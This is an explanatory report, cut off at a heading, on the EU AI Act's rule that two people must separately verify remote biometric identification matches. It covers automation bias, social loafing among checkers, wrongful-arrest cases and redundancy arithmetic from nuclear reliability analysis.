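# Two-person verification of AI outputs and social loafing among human checkers

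## What does a human checker of a face match do?

In two-person verification, two people check the same item before anyone acts on it. Nurses do this with high-risk drugs and pilots with instrument settings. Under the European Union's AI Act, no one may act on a remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. For automated decisions in general, one person can be enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene.

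Remote biometric identification means identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data, such as a face, with a reference database. The European Commission's *Recital 17*, in the preamble to the AI Act, excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who she claims to be, such as the one that unlocks a phone. It also distinguishes "real-time" systems, which compare faces as a camera films them, from "post" systems, which use pictures taken earlier. Much police work is of the "post" kind, such as when an officer wants to identify someone in a still from a shop camera.

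### From a photograph to a list of strangers

The officer submits the still, called the probe image. The software finds the face in it, turns it upright and shrinks it, often to 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network converts the result into a template, a set of numbers that should be much the same for any photograph of the same person. The software compares the template with those in the database and gives each pair a similarity score. It then ranks the faces by score and shows those at the top, according to the US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). Each face on that list is a candidate match, a person whom the system proposes as the one in the probe image before any human has confirmed it.

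The score is easy to misread because each developer uses its own scale (some run from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 19,000, others from 2 to 3) and no standard defines a strong match. The National Academies therefore warn against reading a score as a probability or a "percentage match". Yet some police systems display scores as percentages. An expert statement from NACDL (2019), the US association of criminal defence lawyers, gives "Match 96.03%" as an example of what an analyst may see. This figure doesn't measure the chance that the match is wrong, but an analyst could understandably infer that the chance is about 4 percent.

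The number of candidates depends on the system's settings. A casino that wants an alert when a banned gambler walks in sets a similarity threshold, and the software sends no alert for matches below it. Criminal investigators usually work without a threshold, so the system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces whether or not the person they want is in the database. If the police have never photographed that person, the list looks like any other, but every face on it is wrong. In 2019 the New York Police Department's system returned 200 or more candidates, according to NACDL.

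In an account of American practice written for defence lawyers, Garvie (2023) writes that the officer who ran the search must then determine which photo on the list, if any, is a likely match. The officer compares two photographs side by side and judges whether they show the same person. This requires little memory because both faces are in view.

A human checker can compare scars and moles, which mostly disappear when the software shrinks the picture. A mark that is plainly visible in one photograph and absent from the other may rule a candidate out. The National Academies give this as a reason why human reviewers value high-resolution images. When the image is a blurred frame from a ceiling camera, the checker has little more information than the software had.

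### Confirming the wrong person, rejecting the right one

A checker can confirm a false match, which names the wrong person, or reject a true one. The checker may make both errors at once by passing over the right face and choosing a stranger further down the list.

Long lists make the first mistake hard to avoid. The National Academies describe a search with a badly blurred photograph against 12 million police portraits. One algorithm did find the right man, but at rank 16, so a reviewer would have had to reject 15 strangers whom the software rated as more similar. Another algorithm put him at rank 42. Suppose that a reviewer wrongly accepts a stranger only 1 time in 100. Over 50 strangers the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is

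1 − (1 − 0.01)^50 ≈ 0.40,

or about 40 percent. The same sum for a list of 200 gives about 87 percent. This is an illustration, and it treats every face as equally tempting and every judgment as separate from the last, which no real reviewer's judgments are. Still, it shows how a person who is nearly always right about a single pair can often be wrong about a search.

A higher threshold would shorten the list and spare the reviewer some of these temptations, but it would also exclude true matches with low scores. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British forces instead lobbied to use a system with known bias against women, young people and ethnic minorities, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

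A checker who rejects a true match leaves the police with an unidentified suspect, but one who confirms a false match may lead officers to arrest the wrong person. The *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), from the US departments of Homeland Security and Justice and the White House science office, recommends treating a candidate match only as an investigative lead and never as the sole basis for identification or probable cause. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a wrongful-arrest suit against a detective, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

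But a human look at the photographs does not supply the missing corroboration, as an English case shows. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. They held him for close to ten hours. He had been matched to the man in the security footage by a search of the national police database, which holds around 19 million custody photographs and is searched about 25,000 times a month. Thames Valley Police told Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, that the arrest rested on the investigating officers' visual assessment after the match, so the human check failed to catch the error. Choudhury says that the suspect looked about ten years younger than him and had no beard, and that the officers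 who came to interview him told him they could see from the pictures that he was the wrong man.

Nobody knows how common such cases are. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counted over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years, but that includes only the cases that came to light and doesn't give an error rate. Correct matches that a checker rejects are even harder to count, because the people who benefit have no reason to complain.

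### Leaning on the machine, leaning on a colleague

Carelessness and bad pictures partly explain why an officer would confirm a face match that another officer can see is wrong. Another cause is a more specific failing that psychologists call automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. It produces two kinds of mistake.

An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a 2016 email in which Tesla's then president, who was testing the company's driver-assistance system, wrote that he had grown so comfortable that he drove past his exits while busy with messages and calls. In a face search, an investigator makes this kind of error by dropping a suspect because the software left him off the list.

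A commission error is following a wrong machine recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. A driver makes one by obeying the satnav past a "road closed" sign. In a more serious case, a casino's face recognition system in Reno, Nevada, matched a visitor, Jason Killinger, with a man who had received a trespass notice. Killinger carried a driver's licence that identified him as someone else. The arresting officer accepted the match and suggested that an employee of the state's motor vehicle department might have conspired to produce the licence, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. A detective later looked at footage of the man with the trespass notice and saw that he and Killinger were different people. She found no evidence of the conspiracy.

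The obvious remedy is to add another checker. Human redundancy means giving the same checking task to more than one person to raise reliability, as when both halves of a couple check that the stove is off before a holiday. Engineers do this with pumps and circuits, and a spare part helps a great deal if it fails independently of the first. But Cymek, Jahn and Manzey point out in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that two checkers who know about each other are no longer independent, because this knowledge may change how they work.

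One such change is social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task because others share it. Reynolds, writing for the British Psychological Society, gives the familiar example of a group project in which some members let the others do the work. Laziness is only part of the explanation. According to a theory that Cymek and colleagues cite, people work hard at a shared task only to the extent that they expect their own effort to affect the result. One diligent person can usually check a machine's output completely, so a colleague may reasonably conclude that a second thorough check would add little. If both reason this way, neither checks thoroughly.

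Diffusion of responsibility, which is closely related to social loafing, means feeling less responsible for an outcome because others are responsible too. For example, a street lamp stays dark for weeks because every neighbour assumes another has reported it. Diffusion of responsibility describes a feeling, while loafing describes effort, and a checker's effort doesn't always match how responsible they feel. A checker may feel fully responsible for a case but still skim it at the end of a long shift, or may feel that the decision belongs to a colleague but still go through every step because the form requires it.

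### Less effort, or the same mistake twice

Two signatures under a false match can come about in two ways, and much of the argument over two-person rules mixes them up.

Perhaps each checker tried less hard, only glancing at the two photographs because they relied on the other to catch any mistake. Either of them might have noticed that the noses differ if they had checked alone. In that case, the problem is how the two checkers work together, and changing that arrangement might fix it.

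Or perhaps both checkers worked carefully and the same machine output misled them. A search of 19 million photographs returns the strangers whose faces come out most similar, so the checkers' task is hardest when the machine is wrong. Both look at the same poor still and may see the same score, and the National Academies warn that operators' readings of such scores can bias the human review. They may also share a difficulty with faces of another race, which is a well-documented human weakness. Errors are correlated when two checkers make them on the same cases more often than chance would produce, and asking both people to try harder may do little to reduce them.

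A face that fools the software need not fool a person, though. According to Biometric Update, a former security officer at the Reno casino declared that he had received up to a dozen false alerts a day with similarity scores of 100 percent, sometimes for people who looked nothing alike. (The casino's security director put the share of false alerts at around 10 percent, and the officer put it closer to 50.) If the officer is right, anyone who looks can easily catch some of the software's errors. When a checker misses one of these, the cause is more likely to be lack of effort or too much trust in the software than a close resemblance.

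The two problems also make each other worse. A checker who has stopped comparing the faces is likely to rely on the machine's proposal, which is already on the screen. When both checkers do this, they share the machine's errors, and from the outside their agreement looks the same as if each had compared the faces.

### What people mean by a second check

"A second person checked it" can mean at least three different things. In the most thorough check, the second person compares the probe image with the candidate's photograph and decides afresh whether they show the same person. This can expose a wrong judgment, especially if the second person does not know what the first one decided.

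Often the second person instead reads the first person's note, such as "match, same ear shape, same scar", and judges whether the conclusion holds up. This reviewer can catch a weak argument or an overlooked objection, but starts from an answer and may look mainly for reasons to accept it. The weakest form of checking is countersigning, where a supervisor confirms that a trained colleague ran the search and filled in the record. Countersigning can stop an unauthorised search but cannot reveal a wrong match, since the supervisor need not have looked at either photograph.

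The difference mattered in Reno, where a lawyer in the city prosecutor's office reviewed the case after the arrest and could not confirm that Killinger was the man in the casino's records. The lawyer passed the question to a detective, who settled it by making the comparison herself, using footage of the other man.

Official wording does not always make clear which activity is required. British police say that a trained user and the investigating officer must both visually assess every potential match from the national database, according to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database. That requirement rules out a countersignature alone, but an officer could meet it either by comparing the two faces from scratch or by glancing at a pair that the trained user has already labelled a match.

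Even a second checker who repeats the comparison in full can miss errors. If they receive only the candidate that the first checker confirmed, they can overturn a false match but cannot recover a true match that the first checker rejected at rank 16. Two people agreeing about a face also doesn't count as two pieces of evidence, because both looked at the same pair of photographs. A work calendar that places the suspect in another city is a different kind of evidence. Choudhury offered the police proof that he had meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but they took him into custody anyway.

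Whether requiring two checkers helps depends on how people behave when they share a task and a screen. The second checker may catch what the first missed, or the two may split the work and the responsibility and both accept the machine's mistakes.

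## What does the EU's two-person rule require?

The rule is in Article 14(5) of the AI Act, part of the article on human oversight, and applies to remote biometric identification systems. The deployer, meaning the body that uses the system under its own authority, may not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities.

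The two-person rule does not apply yet. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include remote biometric identification, were originally due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke marks up its changes in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties for biometric systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The Commission proposed the delay so that technical standards would be ready before enforcement began, according to Solarczyk Krausová's *The EU AI Act and Criminal Justice*. The Omnibus seems to have left the two-person rule unchanged. The European Commission's online text of the Act has labels wherever the Omnibus changed it, and there are none on *Article 14*, which contains the rule.

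### Which searches and which actions

Article 14(5) covers the systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. That point includes remote biometric identification but, like Recital 17, excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity (extract in Statewatch's *Annex I*). So a police officer who searches custody photographs with a still from a shop camera needs a second checker, but a border gate that only compares a traveller with her passport photograph does not.

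The two-person rule also applies to private users. The European Commission gives the example of software that finds public figures in a broadcaster's archive by comparing faces and voices with a reference database. As Article 14(5) is worded, an archivist who wanted to label an old interview based on a match would first need a colleague to confirm it.

A listed system is exempt from the two-person rule if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, because Article 6(3) then takes it out of the high-risk category. The provider, meaning the body that develops the system and puts it on the market, makes that assessment itself, and no regulator reviews it beforehand (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's draft guidelines call for a narrow reading of these exemptions. A police face search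 would be unlikely to qualify.

The phrase "no action or decision" is broad. American guidance lets officers follow up a candidate match as a lead, but under the EU wording following it up is already an action. An officer who wanted to request a man's phone records because the software had named him would have to wait for the second checker. A police force might argue that preliminary enquiries don't count, since the Act doesn't define "action". The rule also covers a casino that wants to call the police about a banned gambler. Two people should confirm the match first, because the call is the casino's own action.

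The rule applies only when the system has produced an identification and somebody wants to act on it. If a checker rejects every candidate on the list, nobody has to check the rejection, even if one of the candidates was the right person. The second checker is there to stop commission errors, and the rule doesn't require anyone to look again for a suspect the software left off the list.

### Two people who can say no

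"Natural persons" is the legal term for human beings, so a second face recognition program can't serve as the second checker, however accurate. Both people must confirm the match. If there are only two checkers and one says no, the deployer may not act. Article 14(5) has no procedure for handling such a disagreement. An office could show the photographs to a third colleague and then a fourth until it had two confirmations. That would defeat the purpose of the rule, but the wording doesn't clearly forbid it.

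The Act sets no minimum for competence or training, such as a pass mark or a number of hours. It also doesn't require evidence that the checkers are good at telling unfamiliar faces apart. "Authority" is easier to define because Article 14(4) requires that the people who oversee a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. A trainee who is afraid to contradict the sergeant who ran the search lacks that ability in practice.

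The word "verified" seems to exclude mere countersigning, because both people must verify the identification itself. It is less clear whether the second person must also compare the faces or may just read the first person's note and agree.

The preamble makes the rule easier to satisfy. EU laws open with numbered recitals, which help courts to interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, the two people may come from one or more entities, and one of them may be the person who operates the system. A police force could therefore send its matches to a laboratory in another city, or the officer who ran the search could check the match with a colleague. The second option requires only one extra person, but the officer may already have chosen the still, read the case file and formed a suspicion before making the comparison.

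The recital adds that the requirement "should not pose unnecessary burden or delays" and suggests that automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be sufficient. Article 14(5) still requires the verifications themselves, and a log entry can only be evidence that they took place. A reading more generous to the deployer would accept two clicks logged under two names.

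### Does "separately" rule out seeing the first answer?

The final Act does not define "separately", so it is unclear whether two people have "separately verified" a match if the second sees the first's verdict. For example, an analyst might mark two photographs as a match, and a colleague who sees that verdict beside them might look for five seconds and click "confirm". The Act does define remote biometric identification systems. Stakeholders had asked for a definition of "remote biometric identification" during the consultation before the 2021 proposal, according to *Facial Recognition Related Provisions in EC Draft AI Regulation* (2021).

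"Separately" may only mean that each person makes their own check and answers for it under their own name. The colleague has done that, though hastily. Recital 73 supports this looser reading because under it the checks should avoid delay, the operator can be one of the two people, and log entries may be enough. The drafters also could have added "without knowing the other's conclusion" but did not. Even on this reading, "separately" rules out two officers looking at one screen together and entering a joint decision.

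On the stricter reading, the word requires a blinded check, in which the second person doesn't know the first one's answer. The rule's purpose supports this reading. Recital 73 justifies the "enhanced human oversight requirement" by the significant consequences of an incorrect match, and Article 14(1) requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively". Laux and Ruschemeier treat effectiveness as the legal standard for another duty in the same article, making overseers aware of automation bias. They reject the view that a provider is not responsible for whether its measures succeed. A court that reasoned the same way about the two-person rule would ask whether the colleague's five-second look could have exposed the analyst's mistake.

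Courts seem more likely to adopt the looser reading, because the recital fits it so well. But the duty does not apply until December 2027, so no court has had to enforce it yet. A deployer that blinds its second checker complies under either reading. Experiments could test whether blinding also catches more errors.

Official guidance could settle the matter, but the Commission's guidance so far is mostly about other topics. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on remote biometric identification, but they deal with which systems count as high-risk. The Act also relies on harmonised standards, which are technical specifications meant to help providers apply its requirements, but none had appeared when Laux and Ruschemeier wrote in 2025.

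### The provider's screen and the deployer's rota

Article 14(5) requires the oversight measures described in Article 14(3) to ensure that two people check the output. The provider may build these measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

A provider might build the check into the system by hiding a candidate's name until two users have logged in and each has entered a decision. Or it might leave the check to the deployer and write in the manual that a second trained officer must check every match. The built-in check is harder to skip on a busy night, although officers who share passwords can defeat it. The screen design also determines whether the second officer sees the first one's verdict, so a software designer may decide whether the second check is blind long before a court considers the question.

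Laux and Ruschemeier describe a weakness in this division of labour. Article 14 places the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on the provider alone. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but how far people lean on a machine also depends on the workload and the working environment, which the deployer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers share the duty through Article 26(2), which requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They call this reading plausible, but the Act does not state it explicitly.

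Adding a second checker leaves more outside a software company's control. Whether the two colleagues rely too much on each other may depend on who works with whom, how many cases they must clear in an hour and what happens to the one who keeps disagreeing.

### What the log records about the checkers

Article 12(3), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12* reproduces, sets a minimum for the logs of these systems:

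- the start and end of each period of use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data for which the search led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result under Article 14(5)

The minimum log does not include what each person decided, how long each one looked, or whether one had seen the other's answer. Two people who checked carefully could therefore leave the same record as two who clicked by reflex. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that an expert could examine the time stamps of oversight decisions for signs of inattention, but the Act requires times only for the use of the system as a whole. Solarczyk Krausová describes the logs as a digital audit trail with which courts can verify exactly how the police processed evidence, but a court could learn little about the human check from the required log beyond the checkers' names.

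The names are still useful because a defence lawyer can try to question both people who confirmed a match about what they compared and what they already knew. A provider may also log more than the minimum, and a deployer will need those extra records to find out whether its second check works.

### When the police may drop the second person

Article 14(5) does not require two checkers for policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to detention or refused entry. Recital 73 justifies the exemption only by the "specificities" of these areas, and the Act contains no test for what is disproportionate.

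As worded, the exemption depends on a law, so a police chief cannot simply waive the second check. Some human review is still required even under the exemption, because the rest of Article 14 continues to apply. According to Solarczyk Krausová, the Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police handle personal data, also generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and harm a person's legal position. An exempt police force would therefore still need one person, but not two, to review a match before an arrest.

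Live face recognition is the hardest case for the rule. The Act bans police from using it in public places except to search for certain victims and missing people, to prevent grave and imminent threats, or to find suspects in serious crimes. Each use normally needs advance permission from a judge or an independent authority. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices connect these limits to Article 14, under which two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. A wanted man who walks past a camera in a railway station may be on a train before the second person has looked, and a government could cite such a case to call the rule disproportionate. But a hurried mistake can also do serious harm, since officers may stop a stranger within minutes.

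It isn't clear which member states, if any, have used the exemption, and a German bill shows how hard it can be to tell. In the interior ministry's draft, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2026), proposed sections 9a and 63b would let the Federal Criminal Police Office compare biometric data, such as a photograph of a wanted person, with publicly accessible internet data. The office would have to log the processing steps and the person it was looking for, and it would normally need a court order to have a body outside the EU carry out the comparison. Neither section mentions a second checker or states that requiring one would be disproportionate.

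If such a search counts as remote biometric identification, the EU's two-person rule probably still applies, even though the German draft doesn't mention it. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, and omitting the rule from a national law is hardly the same as considering it disproportionate. But an investigator who reads only the German text would not learn that a second person must check the match. For automated data analysis, a separate power in section 9b, the draft explicitly requires specially trained staff and forbids decisions that seriously affect someone and rest on the analysis alone. According to the Humanistische Union, campaign groups have objected that German plans to let police use such tools lack human review of the automated analyses.

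Specialists can also overlook the rule. In a 2026 account of police image recognition, Solarczyk Krausová writes that "a human must verify and confirm" a match but does not mention a second person.

Police use of face recognition was among the hardest subjects in the negotiations over the Act. Biometric Update reported that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, pressed for exceptions for law enforcement, while some members of the European Parliament wanted to ban the technology altogether. The two-person rule, which lets governments exempt their police, looks like a compromise between those positions, although the report does not discuss the rule itself.

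### One bias named, others left out

Laux and Ruschemeier write that the reference to automation bias was already in the Commission's draft of 21 April 2021, though the records offer little explanation of why. An opinion of the Parliament cited experiments and warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement. It also noted that putting a human in the loop is not always a feasible remedy. The final recitals contain no such warning.

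Article 14(4)(b) requires that overseers be enabled "to remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output, known as automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU provision that explicitly names a cognitive bias, and they find it odd that the Act names only this one. They fear that providers will merely add a paragraph to the manual telling users that the bias exists. They think the Act should require measures that make the bias less likely. They propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research, so that providers would have to keep up with what psychologists learn about causes and remedies.

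They do not discuss the two-person rule, but their argument is relevant to it. Article 14 would have both checkers warned about relying on the machine, but does not require a warning about relying on each other. It does not mention social loafing or diffusion of responsibility, although it creates conditions in which both could arise. If the standards did refer to the state of research, they would need to include research on people who check together as well as on people who check a machine alone.

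The two-person rule avoids one problem that Laux and Ruschemeier find in the awareness duty, the difficulty of proving a breach. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves that automation bias caused it, so they expect courts to depend on expert witnesses. Under the two-person rule, an inspector need only check whether the log contains two names. But this also gives deployers a reason to record two names and do nothing more, because the quality of the second check is as hard to prove as awareness.

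Laux and Ruschemeier also note that the Act, by singling out people who wrongly follow a machine, treats wrongly rejecting its advice as the lesser problem. The two-person rule has the same preference, since a deployer needs two confirmations to act on a match but none to drop it. Someone in Alvi Choudhury's position would have reason to welcome this, provided that the second officer really checks the match, but a burglary victim may object if their case goes nowhere because a tired officer rejected a true match.

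Private deployers face a further risk if the second check is purely formal, because the EU's general data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated result, even where a person had formal power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company can meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still have made an automated decision under data protection law. This could happen to a shop that bars a customer after two employees approve the software's match without checking it properly.

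## How much should a second checker help in theory?

Engineers add backup parts because two parts rarely fail at once. Suppose a car has two separate brake circuits, either of which can stop it, and each fails 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, both circuits fail 1 time in 100. With a third such circuit, all three fail 1 time in 1,000. The example comes from Jonathan Bendor's work on redundancy in government, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes.

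The same sum applies to two people who check a face match. Let m be the probability that a checker misses an error, which here means confirming a false match. If both checkers have the same m and their misses are independent, then

P(both miss) = m².

With m = 0.1, a lone checker misses 10 percent of false matches and the pair misses 1 percent.

Independence is a demanding condition because it requires that a miss by the first checker give no reason to expect one from the second. Two brake circuits with separate pipes may come close to meeting it, but two officers looking at the same blurred still image probably don't.

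### When both miss the same errors

Checkers who work separately can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose that 1 false match in 10 shows a close lookalike, which each checker wrongly confirms 55 percent of the time, and that each checker wrongly confirms only 5 percent of the rest. Each checker then misses 10 percent of false matches overall. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss 1 percent. But both confirm a lookalike about 30 percent of the time (0.55 × 0.55), so the pair misses 3.25 percent, and nearly all of these joint misses are lookalikes. A third checker would lower the figure to about 1.7 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if all three checkers' misses were independent.

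Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation, r, which is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both checkers always miss the same errors. The formula becomes

P(both miss) = m² + r·m(1 − m).

We can picture r as the share of cases in which the second checker copies the first one's answer instead of judging afresh. The formula also holds when nobody copies, as in the lookalike example, where r is 0.25. With m = 0.1 and r = 0.3, 3.7 percent of false matches get past both checkers. That is nearly four times the 1 percent that would get past independent checkers, but still much better than one checker's 10 percent.

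A modest correlation matters so much because m² is small. It also limits how much a second checker can help, even when both checkers are careful. Once the first checker has missed an error, the second misses it with probability m + r(1 − m), which is never less than r. At r = 0.3, the second checker therefore catches at most 70 percent of the first one's misses, however low m is.

The correlation can also be slightly negative if one checker is good at the cases the other finds hard. A pair in which one person studies ears and the other studies scars might come closer to this than two people from the same training course. Bakx (2010), in *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration*, raises a similar concern about the two pilots of an Apache attack helicopter. They have similar training and normally belong to the same unit, which helps them work as a team but could make it hard for either to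 offer a fresh perspective.

### Dependence levels from nuclear power

Safety analysts at nuclear power plants have long had to quantify this problem. Their standard reference, Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983), explains how to estimate the chance that operators will make errors. It defines two tasks as dependent if success or failure at one changes the chance of failure at the other. This definition explicitly covers tasks done by different people, according to Whaley and Kelly's *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (2012).

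The handbook has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that the second task fails if the first has failed. Yang and Park (2026) reproduce the formulas in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. The last two columns below apply them to two checkers who each miss 10 percent of errors when working independently.

| Dependence | Chance that the second misses after the first has missed | Value for m = 0.1 | Both miss |
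|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | m | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19m) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6m) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.29% |
| High | (1 + m) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Yang and Park show that all five formulas are weighted averages of m and 1. The weight on 1 is 5 percent for low dependence, 14.3 percent for moderate and 50 percent for high. If both checkers have the same miss rate, this weight equals the correlation r. A correlation of 0.3 therefore lies between moderate and high dependence.

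An analyst chooses the level of dependence by judging how closely the tasks are related in function, place and time. Two officers who compare the same pair of photographs at the same desk, minutes apart, would score high on all three. If their dependence is "high" in the handbook's sense, the second officer catches 45 percent of the errors the first one missed, instead of 90 percent.

The levels are less exact than they look. Yang and Park write that Swain and Guttmann assigned the weights without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them once data became available. Analysts have still used the formulas unchanged for more than four decades.

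Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from an experiment in which students operated a simulated nuclear plant. For eight pairs of start-up actions, they obtained weights from 20 to 100 percent. These figures are very uncertain, since each comes from 12 to 16 trials, and one estimate of 100 percent rests on a single trial in which both actions failed. Yang and Park also assumed that an action unaffected by earlier ones fails only 1 time in 1,000. The students failed some actions in a quarter or a third of the trials, so their failure rate for unaffected actions may be much higher, which would make the weights too high. Each student also performed the successive actions alone, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly one person's error affects another's. An organisation would have to estimate r for its own checkers from their answers.

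Whaley and Kelly give a more helpful explanation of dependence, tracing it to a mindset, a wrong understanding of the situation that persists from one action to the next. If the first error was only a slip, the next error is no more likely than usual. For example, an officer who means to reject a match but clicks "confirm" does not make a colleague's judgment any worse. But if the officer mistakes a shadow on the cheek for a scar and writes "same scar" in the case notes, a colleague who reads them may see a scar too.

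Whaley and Kelly think that long intervals and different crews don't guarantee independence, because a whole organisation can share a mindset. They consider new information the best way to break that mindset, if it changes how people understand the situation. For a face match, this could be a sharper photograph or an alibi. They present much of this as new guidance that nobody had yet evaluated for practical use. The guidance concerns nuclear operators and draws on general psychological research, with no tests on pairs of checkers.

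### How much slack cancels the gain

The calculations so far assume that each checker works as hard in a pair as alone. Cymek and colleagues question that assumption, and cite D. M. Clarke's theoretical framework for human redundancy in hazardous systems (2005) on how duplicating people differs from duplicating parts.

How far would effort have to fall before two checkers were no better than one? Suppose again that a lone checker misses 10 percent of errors, and let s be the miss rate of each checker in a pair. With independent misses, the pair only equals the lone checker when

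s² = 0.1, so s ≈ 0.32.

If two checkers miss errors independently, each person's detection rate would have to drop from 90 percent to about 68 percent for the pair to do no better than one person working properly. Each would then be missing about three times as many errors as before.

Correlation reduces this margin. At r = 0.3 the condition is

s² + 0.3·s(1 − s) = 0.1, so s ≈ 0.22,

and the gain has gone once each checker's detection falls to about 78 percent. At r = 0.5 it has gone at about 83 percent. If both checkers always miss the same errors, any slackening at all leaves the pair worse than a single careful person.

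People who are very good alone can also slacken less before the benefit of pairing disappears. If two checkers would each catch 99 percent of errors alone, the benefit is gone once each catches only 90 percent in the pair, assuming their misses are independent. If they would each catch 60 percent alone, each would have to fall to about 37 percent. So a second checker may add least where the first is already excellent, even if both slacken only slightly.

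How much a second checker helps depends on which checker becomes less careful. The pair misses an error only when both checkers miss it, so if the first still catches 90 percent of errors, a careless second checker can't bring the pair below that. A second checker who catches half of all errors, independently of the first, still cuts the pair's misses from 10 percent to 5. The loss comes when the first checker also relaxes, knowing that a colleague will look later. If the first now catches 80 percent and the second 50, the pair misses 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent, the same as one careful checker. An office that compares only the quality of its second checks with that of its first checks could overlook this loss.

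Experiments such as those by Cymek and colleagues have measured drops in effort among people who share a checking task. The arithmetic alone can only show how large a drop would matter.

### Sagan's guards

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, American officials and experts called for more guards at nuclear sites. In response, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards can make a site less secure. One of his reasons is social loafing, which he calls social shirking.

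Sagan illustrated this with assumed numbers, which Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examines in a reply. A lone guard has an effectiveness of 75 percent. Every guard added subtracts 15 percentage points from the effectiveness of each member of the force, so with six guards nobody does anything useful. Bunn finds it more plausible that each addition multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. This also means a loss of 15 percent, but of what remains each time. The two assumptions produce very different forces:

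| Guards | Force effectiveness, subtracting 15 points each time | Force effectiveness, multiplying by 0.85 each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Under Sagan's assumption, the force is most effective with two guards, and with five it is less effective than a lone guard. Under Bunn's alternative, effectiveness levels off at about 92 percent, then declines slowly. Bunn notes that many facilities around the world employ large numbers of guards, so the people with experience of securing them evidently don't believe that effectiveness collapses after a handful. This is weak evidence, because managers may also hire guards to reassure the public, but it is hard to believe that six guards are worth nothing, as Sagan's assumption implies.

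This dispute hardly matters for a two-person rule, because under both versions a second person helps despite the shirking. Each guard's effectiveness would have to fall from 75 to 50 percent to cancel the gain, and Sagan assumed a fall to 60. His argument about shirking counts more against large groups of checkers than against pairs.

That conclusion changes if the guards, or checkers, also tend to miss the same things. In Sagan's model, shirking lowers everyone's effectiveness, but the remaining failures are independent. If two people each catch 60 percent of errors, as his assumption implies, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the pair catches 77 percent. That is barely more than the 75 percent one person catches working alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the pair catches 72 percent, which is less than one person working alone. Neither the loss of effort nor the correlation would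 cancel the gain by itself. When two people check the same machine's output, this combination seems more dangerous than shirking alone.

Bunn's main objection is that no public data showed how strong shirking was or how it varied with the size of the force. A larger force might even reduce shirking. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn expects they would be more likely to stand and fight in a larger force. Similarly, a junior officer who doubts a face match might be more willing to say so if a colleague must also sign.

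Bunn adds that performance may fall when an organisation expands its staff in a hurry, because it may make existing guards work longer hours, shorten training or accept weaker recruits. A police force that suddenly needs a second checker for every match could do all three. Each checker's miss rate would then rise even if no checker relied on another.

### Why a sensible checker might do half the work

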